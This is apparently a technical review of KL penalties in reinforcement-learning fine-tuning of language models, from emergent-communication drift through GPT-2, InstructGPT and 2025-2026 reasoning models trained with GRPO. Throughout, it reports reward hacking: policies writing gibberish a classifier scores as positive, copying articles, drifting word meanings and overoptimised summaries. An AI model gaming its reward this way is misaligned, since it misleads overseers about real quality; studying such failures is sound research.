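$$\frac{d}{dt}(s + r - 1) = 2\,(s + r - 1)$$

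so whatever sign $s + r - 1$ has at the start, it keeps and grows. Suppose the executor begins with a slight grasp of English, $r = 0.6$, and the instructor is mostly wrong, $s = 0.3$. The sum is below one, so both probabilities fall to zero. The agents end up with perfect scores and reversed meanings.

Jacob and colleagues then added a second game with the correct buttons swapped, and a second instructor to play it with the same executor. If the instructors start identical, their initial effects on the executor cancel. Each instructor then adapts to what the executor already understands, which reinforces the executor's original reading. Jacob and colleagues proved that an executor that starts with $r$ above one half always ends up following English. The proof covers only these very simple agents and requires the two instructors to start from the same point.

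The experiments used MiniRTS, a strategy game in which players build armies and attack each other's bases. An instructor network chose among the 500 most common instructions from human games, and an executor network controlled the units. Both networks learned from human play before they trained together to win. Some pairs trained only under the original rules. In the multitask version, one executor worked with three instructors, each playing under different rules.

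| Executor | Wins with its own instructor | Wins with an instructor that imitates people |
|---|---|---|
| One set of rules | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Three sets of rules | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| One set of rules, three times the training | 86.9% | 59.2% |
| Three sets of rules, three times the training | 90.6% | 67.2% |

The multitask executor won more games with the unfamiliar instructor, which Jacob and colleagues take as a sign of less drift. But it also won more with its own instructor, and after the shorter training, switching instructors hurt the two executors by almost the same amount, 17.3 and 15.8 points. After longer training, the drops were 27.7 and 23.4 points. Part of each drop may come from poorer strategy, since the imitating instructor was never trained to win.

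A direct check of word meanings gives better support. The researchers told each executor to build a particular kind of unit and recorded what it built. The probabilities of building something else, summed over the kinds of unit, were 2.98 for the executor trained on one set of rules and 1.98 for the multitask one. The meaning of "swordman" was especially unstable. Spearmen are slightly stronger in this game, so an executor that built a spearman when told to build a "swordman" tended to win more often.

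### Would a full KL penalty have preserved the meaning?

The language-model reward of Lee and colleagues is the clearest case of form without meaning. It differs from a standard KL penalty in omitting the policy's own log-probability, although their training added a separate entropy bonus that partly made up for this. More importantly, their language model never received the French sentence, so it may well give "a dog sitting on a rock" a higher probability than "a child sitting on a rock", even when the French says *enfant*.

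A standard KL penalty would use the pretrained translator, which takes the French as input, as the reference model. Suppose the translator gives "child" a probability of 0.8 at some point in the sentence and "punk" 0.00001. A policy that always writes "child" there diverges from it by 0.2 nats, and one that always writes "punk" diverges by 11.5. Such a penalty protects meaning to the extent that the reference model has learned which words fit the input.

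Lu and colleagues tried a full KL penalty in the translation game, and both the German and the English were worse than with no constraint. When they removed the entropy term and kept only the log-probability reward, both scores beat the unconstrained version, so they attributed the harm to the entropy term. But their reference was a general model of photo captions, which had no access to the French. A policy that matched it exactly would write random captions, and the entropy term pushes the policy towards that variety. With a translator as the reference, the same term would mainly preserve different ways of translating the sentence. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the penalty as later systems use it.

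Of these studies, only the scene-description game study tested a penalty against a reference model that had the same input as the policy. The penalty kept the messages' form from collapsing and limited their loss of meaning, but people still understood them less well than before.

A penalty on the writer also doesn't stop the reader from changing. In MiniRTS, the instructions remained ordinary English, but the executor's response to them changed. This is less of a danger when a frozen reward model scores the text. But a model that writes a chain of thought also reads it, and training changes both how the model writes the words and how it uses them.

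## 2019 to 2024: pretrained language models with and without the penalty

The agents in the translation and scene-description games were small networks trained on little text, so they are weak evidence about models pretrained on a large part of the web. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to fine-tune such a model, GPT-2. They used a KL penalty in their main experiments and also published samples from runs without it, which show whether pretraining alone kept the model readable.

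### A reward learned from people's choices

OpenAI had pretrained GPT-2 on web pages, and the main experiments used a version with 774 million parameters. In two of the four tasks, the model continued a book excerpt by 24 tokens. The continuation had to be positive and happy in one task and vividly descriptive in the other. In the remaining two tasks, the model summarized either Reddit posts or the CNN and Daily Mail articles that Paulus and colleagues had used.

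People read four texts by the model and picked the best one. To build the reward model, the researchers took a copy of GPT-2, added an output layer that gives a single score $r$, and trained it to make the human choices probable under

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{4} e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ to $y_4$ are the texts and $b$ is the one the person picked. If one text scores 1 and the other three score 0, the reward model expects people to pick the first about 48% of the time.

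The researchers then trained the policy with PPO on this score minus a KL penalty, the objective that Jaques and colleagues had used for melodies and chatbots. They had three reasons for the penalty. It encourages variety, as an entropy bonus does. It also keeps the policy's texts similar to those the reward model learned from, where the reward model's scores are most reliable. In the two style tasks, people judged only the style, so the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

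People preferred the model trained on 5,000 human choices to the original GPT-2 in 88% of cases for positive continuations and 86% for descriptive ones. All 5,000 choices were between texts that GPT-2 had written before reward training, so if the policy had found odd text that the reward model overrated, no new human judgement would have corrected the score. The program gave a fixed score of −1 to any continuation without a full stop near the end, but this rule did nothing to keep the words before the full stop sensible.

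### Adjusting beta to a target

Runs with the same beta but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and let the program adjust beta to reach it:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{D_t - D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

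$D_t$ is the current KL divergence from the reference model, and "clip" limits values to the given range. Suppose the target is 10 nats, the policy has reached 15 and beta is 0.100. The relative error is 0.5, which clip reduces to 0.2, so beta rises by 2% to 0.102. If the policy later falls to 9.5 nats, the error is −0.05 and beta drops by half a percent. At the fastest rate, beta doubles in about 35 updates.

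The targets were 10 nats for positive continuations and 6 for descriptive ones. Ten nats over 24 tokens is an average of 0.42 nats per token, which limits how often the policy can write nonsense. Suppose GPT-2 gives every token in a 24-token string of gibberish a probability of one in a thousand. A policy that always wrote this string would diverge from GPT-2 by 166 nats. A policy held at 10 nats could write it in at most about 6% of its samples.

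### What GPT-2 wrote without the penalty

For a more controlled test, the researchers replaced the human judgements with a small classifier trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. The reward was the classifier's log-odds that the text was positive. They trained one policy on this reward alone and another with an added entropy bonus. The table shows how the models continued a passage that ends "He had given her so much and she".

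| Training | Continuation |
|---|---|
| Before reward training | "had been unable to give it back." |
| Reward only | "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" |
| Reward and entropy bonus | "equally particularlyprisinglyprisingly Liam Liam! Love this ride instantly" |

Both trained policies reached an average reward of about 8.0, which means that the classifier considered their text 99.97% likely to be positive.

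The policy trained on the reward alone produced the same nonsensical string in all six published samples, even though they continue three unrelated passages. With an entropy bonus, the samples were somewhat more varied, but they still did not read as English, and all six contained "Love this ride instantly".

An entropy bonus on its own is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference model gives every string of tokens the same probability. The best policy then depends only on the reward, so it gives English text no higher probability than noise that earns the same reward.

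With the KL penalty, a model trained on the same classifier wrote gushing, repetitive text that was still English, such as "I love this. I love this whole room."

This experiment is evidence, for one model and one reward, against two of the rival explanations for the decline of degenerate text: pretraining and small policy updates. GPT-2 was a fluent pretrained model and PPO limited every update, but training still led the policy to write strings that GPT-2 would almost never write.

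It is less clear how far the result extends. The classifier was trained on product reviews but scored passages from books, so it was probably easy to exploit. Ziegler and colleagues published no samples from a run without the penalty that used a reward model trained on human choices. GPT-2 is also small by later standards. The largest model OpenAI had trained this way by 2022 had more than 200 times as many parameters.

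### A bug that reversed the reward

A programming error provided an accidental test of the penalty by reversing the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text that people liked least. Ziegler and colleagues write that this would usually produce incoherent text, but that the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the model stayed close to natural language.

Their account is confusing, because reversing both signs once would have had the opposite effect. Training normally maximises $r - \beta D$, where $D$ is the divergence. Reversing both terms gives $-r + \beta D$, which rewards the policy for drifting away from English. The outcome they describe corresponds to $-r - \beta D$, with the reward reversed and the penalty working as usual. Most likely, the bug reversed the whole penalised reward and also the penalty inside it, so the two changes to the penalty cancelled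 out.

The instructions had told people to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and found out only after it had finished. They describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". This is an anecdote without published samples, but it fits the classifier experiment, since in both the penalty preserved the form of the text while the reward determined its content.

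### Summaries that copied the article

The summarizers also stayed fluent, but after training on 60,000 human choices, they often copied from the source instead of summarizing in their own words. They copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. The KL penalty coefficient, beta, was 0.03 for the posts and 0.1 for the news.

People preferred the trained model's copies to the human-written summaries for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. A baseline that took the first three sentences beat the trained model on 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles.

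Ziegler and colleagues suggest two reasons for the copying. First, copying is an easy way to be accurate, and their instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, they judged 26 of the model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, compared with 6 on each dataset for GPT-2 before reward training. Second, people can check for copying very quickly, and some of them apparently used it as a shortcut for judging quality.

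The penalty had little effect on copying because GPT-2 already copied some of the time. Suppose GPT-2 copies a whole sentence in 5% of its summaries. A policy that always does so, and otherwise behaves the same, diverges from GPT-2 by $\ln 20$, or about 3 nats. With a beta of 0.1, the policy loses 0.3 points, which is 0.3 standard deviations because the researchers had scaled the reward to have a standard deviation of 1 on GPT-2's own texts. In the molecule experiment, the policy likewise exploited the reward with carbon chains, which were already likely under the reference model.

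Fine-tuning GPT-2 on human-written summaries before applying the reward reduced the copying. The resulting model copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on posts and 30% on news. It also made more mistakes, with 11 of 30 summaries accurate on posts and 20 of 30 on news, and people preferred the summaries from the model that copied more.

Besides the penalty, continued human feedback may have helped keep these summaries fluent. Unlike in the style tasks, people kept judging the policy's latest texts during training, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. A policy that drifted into nonsense would have received low ratings.

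### The penalty becomes standard

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020) returned to Reddit posts with larger models, of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. To prevent the copying problem from recurring, they trained raters closely and checked their judgements throughout the project. They kept the KL penalty, with a beta of 0.05, but now measured it against a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries.

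"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (2020) gave only two reasons for the KL penalty, which were to preserve variety and to keep the summaries similar to those the reward model had seen. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) had also listed coherence. The later paper may have dropped it because people now judged the summary as a whole, so an incoherent summary would lose to a coherent one.

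In this system, a one-point difference in reward between two summaries means that the odds of a person preferring the higher-scoring one are $e$ to 1. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy diverged by 18 nats, so its average penalty was $0.05 \times 18 = 0.9$ points, which offsets the reward gained by raising the chance of being preferred from 50% to 71%.

Three of their runs used the same starting model and the same reward model but different values of beta:

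| Beta | Divergence reached |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 nats |
| 0.07 | 9.4 nats |
| 0.05 | 19.0 nats |

Halving beta, the coefficient of the KL penalty, increased the divergence fivefold. Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise against the reward model by training policies with a range of penalties and asking people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

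A person summarized one post as "I would like to learn how to do gymnastics." A policy that had reached 250 nats wrote a summary of the same post that begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and goes on to complain about a "policy". Its other summaries share phrases such as "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", and most end with "pls" or "pls halp". At roughly 50 tokens per summary, 250 nats is about 5 nats per token, so a typical token in these summaries was about 150 times more likely under the policy than under the reference model.

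The form has drifted severely, but a reader can still tell what most of the posts were about. GPT-2's output without a penalty had no recognizable subject. The difference could come from the stronger model, from a reward model trained on human judgements, or from whatever penalty remained, and these causes can't be separated using the samples alone. The samples do show that a billion-parameter model trained with a reward learned from human judgements could still drift a long way when the penalty was too weak.

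OpenAI then applied the method to general instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a family of models with up to 175 billion parameters. The KL penalty had a beta of 0.02, and the paper's only stated reason for it was to reduce over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it started from, in 85% of comparisons.

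InstructGPT also used the older remedy, adding a term for predicting ordinary pretraining text to its objective, much as Paulus and colleagues had mixed supervised training into their loss. But the InstructGPT researchers had a different aim. They added the term because reward training had lowered the model's scores on standard language tests.

| Training | Size of policy | Beta | Reasons for the penalty |
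|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, style, 2019 | 774 million | Adjusted to hold 6 or 10 nats | Variety, reliable scores, coherence |
| GPT-2, summaries, 2019 | 774 million | 0.03 or 0.1 | Variety, reliable scores |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 0.05 | Variety, reliable scores |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Up to 175 billion | 0.02 | Over-optimisation |

The projects scaled their rewards differently, so the falling values of beta don't show that larger models needed less protection. All the main runs in the table used the penalty, so it's impossible to tell from their fluent output what would have happened without it.

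### Does the best policy explain the gibberish?

Korbak and colleagues attributed failures like GPT-2's to distribution collapse, in which a policy trained on reward alone comes to produce only the highest-scoring text. They argued that trying a wider range of texts during training would not prevent it.

Korbak and colleagues argue against letting a model collapse onto one output, because a model with a full range of answers can also indicate how certain it is, and because a model's most probable output is often poor. They concede that there is a case that a summarizer could collapse onto the best summary without harm, since it needs only one good summary per article.

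In the GPT-2 experiment, distribution collapse explains why the strings were identical, but not why they were nonsense. The policy with the entropy bonus also wrote nonsense, even though it did not collapse completely.

Korbak and colleagues cite Generative Distributional Control as evidence that closeness to a reference model preserves language. Researchers using this method define a target distribution and train the model to match it, instead of maximising a reward. To stop a chatbot from cursing, for example, they take the reference model's distribution, remove every text that contains a curse and rescale the rest. If 5% of the texts contained one, the new distribution diverges from the old by only $\ln(1/0.95)$, about 0.05 nats. The remaining texts keep their relative probabilities, so the target doesn't favour odd phrasing.

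Such methods work well, which shows that staying near a reference model can be enough to preserve language, but not that it is necessary. To test whether it is necessary, researchers have to train strong models without the penalty, which they did on a large scale from 2025, using checked answers as the reward.

### Is the penalty just a way of stopping early?

Training without a penalty could also avoid gibberish if it stopped early enough. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested whether the penalty achieves more than early stopping does.

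The researchers needed too many measurements to pay for human ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels. They then trained GPT-3 policies on a proxy's score and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

The proxy score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score closely followed

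$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $\ln d = a/b - 1$. If $a$ were three times $b$, for instance, the best policy would be at $d = e^2$, which is a divergence of about 55 nats, and training beyond that would make the answers worse.

Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$ and about the same $a$, so the gold score peaked higher and at a larger divergence. More training data for the proxy also reduced over-optimisation. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same divergence and exploited the proxy to almost the same extent, so increasing the policy's size did not reduce over-optimisation in this experiment.

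In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied beta, the coefficient of the KL penalty. Policies trained with a penalty stopped moving away from the initial model sooner. At any given distance, they had the same gold score as policies trained without one but a higher proxy score, so the penalty widened the gap between apparent and real quality. The researchers therefore set beta to zero in all their other reinforcement-learning runs.

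If this holds generally, the KL penalty slows the model's drift from its starting point, and a developer could get the same benefit by stopping training at the right moment. GPT-2's gibberish would then have come from training for too long. In practice, though, a large enough penalty makes the divergence level off on its own. Without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a developer has to know when to stop.

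PPO complicates the comparison because it limits each update, which slows movement away from the starting model even when beta is zero. Gao and colleagues note that this indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty did, and that they don't know why. They also warn that their result on the penalty could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

The evidence on language drift is also limited because the gold model's score doesn't measure readability and wouldn't reveal a flaw that the gold model shares with its proxies. The paper's sample answers come from best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ answers from the original model and keeps the one with the highest score, so they don't show how the policies trained without a penalty wrote.

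Best-of-n sampling also shows that the same divergence can come with different gains in quality. Its divergence from the starting model is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 nats for the best of a thousand answers. Reinforcement learning had to move much further from the starting model for a similar gain. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen this with summaries. At the same average reward, people found the two methods about equally good, although the policy trained with PPO was further from the starting model.

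Other researchers have since tested the formula on algorithms that learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). They used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold model, and the formula fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. This supports the finding that quality rises and then falls, but it doesn't test whether a penalty is equivalent to stopping early.

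### Better reward models tolerate a weaker penalty

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a range of betas with real reward models. They used PPO to train Tülu 2, an openly available chat model with 13 billion parameters, against two reward models, of 13 and 70 billion parameters, that were trained on the same preference data. They measured the results on 11 benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, coding and instruction following.

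With the smaller reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as beta shrank. The larger reward model was more robust, and its best result, at a lower beta, was better than the smaller model's best. The researchers chose a beta of 0.05 for the smaller reward model and 0.0325 for the larger. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models are harder to over-optimise, and extends it to a setting without an artificial gold model.

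The lowest beta gave the highest score on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares the model's answers with those of another model, but the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell. The reward models had learned from GPT-4's preferences, so a policy that followed them more closely also scored higher when GPT-4 was the judge.

This is the clearest evidence from the period that how strong the penalty must be depends on the quality of the reward. It doesn't show that a good reward makes the penalty unnecessary, because Ivison and colleagues tried values between 0.01 and 0.05 but never zero. They also didn't measure fluency, so a fall in mathematics scores could equally come from garbled language or from fluent answers with worse reasoning.

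Even with a penalty, training sometimes collapsed entirely when the researchers went through the prompts more than once, so they stopped after one pass. By then, most groups used a fixed beta, and the controller that held GPT-2 at a target divergence had largely fallen out of use.

### Rare texts with enormous rewards

A policy can stay close to its reference model on average and still produce a few extreme outputs. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analysed when this defeats a KL penalty. This depends on the distribution of the reward's errors, the amounts by which it overrates or underrates a text. Errors are light-tailed if very large ones are extremely rare, as in a normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if the probability of a large error falls more slowly than exponentially.

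They proved that the best policy can become arbitrarily good as the penalty weakens if the errors are light-tailed. But when the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model.

This can happen with a simple policy that writes what the reference model would 99% of the time and otherwise picks one of the reference model's rare texts that the reward overrates by at least $t$. If such texts have a total probability of $p$ under the reference model, the policy's divergence is at most $0.01 \times \ln(1/p)$. The table compares an invented heavy-tailed error, for which $p = 1/t^2$, with a normally distributed one.

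| Error | Overrating $t$ | Probability $p$ | Rise in average reward | Divergence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed | 10,000 | $10^{-8}$ | At least 100 | 0.18 nats |
| Normal | 6 | $10^{-9}$ | About 0.06 | 0.21 nats |

With a beta of 0.1, the heavy-tailed policy incurs a penalty of about 0.02 points for a gain of at least 100. Even if beta were a thousand times larger, the gain would still be much larger than the penalty. The one answer in a hundred could be gibberish, and this would be hard to detect from the average divergence.

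The result shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. In a run of two million samples, the length that Ziegler and colleagues used, a text with a probability of $10^{-8}$ has about a 2% chance of appearing, unless training on intermediate texts makes it more likely. Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, so this probably isn't how the systems of the period failed. They warn that future rewards could be heavy-tailed. This failure cannot occur with a reward that can only be 0 or 1, such as a check on a final answer, because that reward has no tail.

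## 2025 to 2026: reasoning models trained without the penalty

In 2025, several groups that trained language models to solve mathematics problems removed the KL penalty. Strong pretrained models then went through long reinforcement-learning runs with no term holding them near their starting point. These runs are the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether the penalty alone had prevented degenerate text since 2019. In the published results, degenerate text mostly did not return, although some runs without the penalty failed in other ways. The runs do not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the same groups had also replaced the reward model with a check on the final answer. Studies that changed only the penalty or only the reward provide more useful evidence.

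### GRPO and its KL term

Most of these groups used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. PPO usually trains a second network to supply the baseline. GRPO instead samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question and compares each reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

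If 4 of 16 answers are right and a right answer has a reward of 1, every word of a right answer gets an advantage $A_i$ of 1.73 and every word of a wrong one gets −0.58.

*NOVER* (2025) describes the usual reward. A rule compares the final answer with the known one, and a smaller format reward checks that the reasoning and the answer are each inside the required tags. Neither part depends on what the model writes between the reasoning tags.

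With $\rho_{i,t}$ for the probability of a word under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy sampled it, GRPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

where $|y_i|$ is the length of answer $i$. InstructGPT and its predecessors subtracted the KL penalty from the reward. GRPO subtracts it separately, at the end of the formula, and this matters when all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong. Every advantage is then zero, so the reward has no effect, but the KL term still pulls the policy towards the reference model. Without the KL term, such a group does not change the policy at all.

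A 0-or-1 reward limits drift to some extent by itself, because training on a question stops once the policy solves it every time. With a reward model, training continues because some other wording can almost always score slightly higher.

### Why the penalty was dropped

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the KL penalty. The paper's reasoning is that RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from its starting point, but a model that learns long chains of thought can move a long way from it, so the restriction isn't needed. This is an argument that the penalty hinders training, but it doesn't show that the model's language won't drift without it.

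They did not test removing the KL penalty separately either. Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available pretrained model, scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, after training with plain GRPO and 50% after training with their full method. They list five changes that together account for the gain, and removing the penalty is not one of them.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave a fuller argument for dropping the penalty in their variant, Dr. GRPO. In RLHF, the penalty keeps the policy producing text that the reward model can score reliably. They argued that a rule-based answer checker is equally reliable on any output, so the penalty is not needed for this purpose. Dropping it also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs, and they thought it might improve results.

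Checking the answer addresses one of the three reasons Ziegler and colleagues gave for the penalty in 2019, but it does not directly protect variety or coherence, the other two.

The practice spread anyway. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, followed DAPO in removing the KL penalty. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes using GRPO without the penalty to train a 35-billion-parameter model to check proofs.

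### What the models wrote

Yu and colleagues printed excerpts from two solutions to show the model checking its own work, so the excerpts aren't a random sample. In one, the model writes "However, wait a moment, let's rethink about the dihedral angle" while calculating the volume of a tetrahedron. In the other, it calculates that 54.75 people own four particular things, notes that the number must be whole, and tries a different method. The English is a little clumsy but easy to follow.

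They did see gibberish and repeated words, often in the longest answers. They do not say whether the penalty was on at the time, and they blamed a different part of GRPO, the division by $|y_i|$. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −0.58, each word's share is −0.00058 in a 1,000-word answer but only −0.000058 in a 10,000-word one. GRPO therefore discouraged each word least in the longest wrong answers, which were the most likely to contain nonsense.

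Yu and colleagues instead gave every word in the batch equal weight. Liu and colleagues dropped the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, and wrong answers became substantially shorter. Both changes work through the reward and need no reference model, but they make rambling nonsense less likely only to the extent that it tends to end in wrong answers.

Odd text from a fine-tuned model can come from its pretrained base rather than from drift. Liu and colleagues examined DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model from which DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero. Before any reinforcement learning, it interrupted a solution about Pascal's triangle with "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking." A KL penalty would do little to discourage asides like this, because the reference model writes them too. R1-Zero sometimes mixed languages in its reasoning, which is a milder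 problem than degenerate text.

### Small steps can cover a long distance

Without the KL penalty, GRPO still has PPO's clip, usually with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2. A word with a probability of 0.01 can rise to about 0.012 before further increases stop improving the objective. The clip effectively doesn't limit increases for a word at 0.9, because 20% more would be 1.08, and a probability can't exceed 1.

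Yu and colleagues found that this clip made it too hard to raise the probability of rare words. In their first runs, entropy collapsed and the model gave nearly identical answers to the same question. When they raised the clip's upper limit to 28% and kept the lower one at 20%, the policy's entropy recovered. Their method, DAPO, also removed the KL penalty.

Steps of this size add up quickly. Suppose a word starts at a probability of one in a million and training pushes it up by the full 20% after every round of sampling. It reaches one half after

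$$\frac{\ln 500{,}000}{\ln 1.2} \approx 72 \text{ rounds,}$$

or 54 rounds with a limit of 28%. Training runs often last for hundreds or thousands of rounds. A KL penalty against a fixed reference, by contrast, would charge more for the word as its probability rose.

In practice such a climb is unlikely to begin, because a strong model rarely samples such a word, and the word would have to appear repeatedly in better-than-average answers.

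### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether training a policy on its own samples keeps it close to the starting model. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter chat model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and compared supervised training with GRPO that had a 0-or-1 reward and no KL penalty. For each task, they trained dozens of models with different settings, then used unrelated tests of knowledge, common sense and programming to measure how much the models had forgotten.

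Scores on the old tests hardly changed as the model learned the new task with GRPO, but they fell with supervised training, most sharply when the new task was mathematics. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on the new task. This divergence takes the starting model first, the opposite order to the KL penalty. A curve based on it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. The 96% figure that Lambert quotes comes from a toy experiment in which a small network learned to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even.

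In the toy experiment, any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which correct labelling lay closest to the starting network. Supervised training on that labelling caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Forgetting therefore depended on how close the solution was to the starting network, and reinforcement learning caused little of it because the solutions it found were close.

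A short calculation makes this plausible. If the starting model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the smallest change that makes it always right is to remove the wrong answers and keep the relative probabilities of the right ones. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new model} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$ is then $\ln(1/p)$ for the whole text. That is 0.9 nats for a question the model gets right 40% of the time and 6.9 nats for one it gets right once in a thousand tries. Supervised training that taught the model to reproduce one particular solution with a starting probability of $10^{-40}$ would move it by 92 nats, compared with 250 nats for Stiennon and colleagues' over-optimised summarizer.

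These are minimum distances, and training may well move the model further. The principle also applies only among solutions that earn the same reward. It did not protect GPT-2, because its classifier gave nonsense a very high score. Shenfeld and colleagues measured test scores, which would reveal severe damage to the language but not a gradual change in style.

### Three failures called collapse

Researchers who report that training collapsed without the penalty may mean any of these:

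| Failure | What happens | What a reader would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical instability | The software that samples text and the software that trains on it compute different probabilities for the same words, so the updates go wrong | Perhaps nothing until accuracy crashes |
| Loss of variety, or entropy collapse | The policy becomes nearly deterministic and stops trying alternatives | The same answer every time, possibly well written |
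| Degenerate text | The output turns into fragments, word salad or endless repetition | Unreadable text |

One can lead to another, but a graph of falling entropy or a crashing reward does not show that the text was unreadable.

### A crash on a large model

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained two pretrained models directly with reinforcement learning, one with a trillion parameters and one with 104 billion, and ran their comparisons on the smaller one. Without the KL penalty, the gap between the probabilities computed by the sampling software and those computed by the training software kept growing, entropy collapsed, and the reward eventually crashed. With the penalty, all three remained stable.

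They observed numerical instability and loss of variety. They report graphs but no generated text for this comparison, so it is unclear whether the output became degenerate before the crash.

The gap arises because the two programs round numbers differently. If the sampling program gives a rare word a probability of 0.001 and the training program gives it 0.002, the ratio between them is 2 even though the weights are identical, and the update treats the difference as a change in the policy. The method used by Tang and colleagues makes such errors more harmful because it amplifies rare words to get long reasoning out of a model that seldom produces it. It caps the ratio at 5, compared with 1.28 in DAPO, and words above the cap still contribute to the update.

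In a second comparison, the researchers changed how the program calculated this ratio. With the standard calculation, training collapsed within about 800 steps. An existing remedy delayed the collapse to about step 2,700. Training stayed stable when the researchers put the training program's own probability in the numerator. At least two changes could therefore prevent a collapse, the penalty and this numerator, and both reduced the gap between the programs.

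The paper also compares four training algorithms. Among the three that made good progress, those that raised the reward fastest were the least stable. This supports the view that gentle updates protect a model, though here they protected the stability of training rather than the language.

The trillion-parameter model's first stage of training included a KL penalty, with a beta of 0.0001. Tang and colleagues then used the resulting model to write solutions, kept the shortest correct ones, trimmed them, and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on them. The next stage of reinforcement learning had no KL penalty. The researchers report that it was stable, and accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 87.3% to 91.6%. That stage also weighted long answers differently and began with a smaller gap between the programs, so the result does not show that the first stage could have gone without the penalty.

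In one test, Tang and colleagues read the raw output and found that the 104-billion-parameter model kept appending garbled text after its answer and never stopped properly. Their format reward required tags around the reasoning but did not require the text to end after the answer. The model's responses grew longer while the reward stayed flat. The problem went away when they required a closing tag after the answer, followed by an end marker.

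The garbled text appeared after the model had given a correct answer, where anything more it wrote did not affect the reward. The standard first stage included the KL penalty. If this test did too, the penalty failed to prevent the garbled text. Either way, changing the reward was enough to remove the garbled text.

The solutions they print from training are readable but informal. One contains "I might have a brain fart here", and in another the model gives up on a confusing question and writes "I'll wing it and go with 2". They think the model picked up these phrases from internet forums during pretraining.

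### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied only the reward when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems. They trained one version using GRPO, with a reward for passing real tests. They rewarded four others for confidence, each according to a different measure of how strongly the model favoured its own next words. None of the main runs had a KL penalty.

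| After 100 steps | Real tests | Confidence rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Length of response, in tokens | About 5,300 | 731 to 1,049 |
| Entropy of the response | 0.92 | 0.10 to 0.21 |
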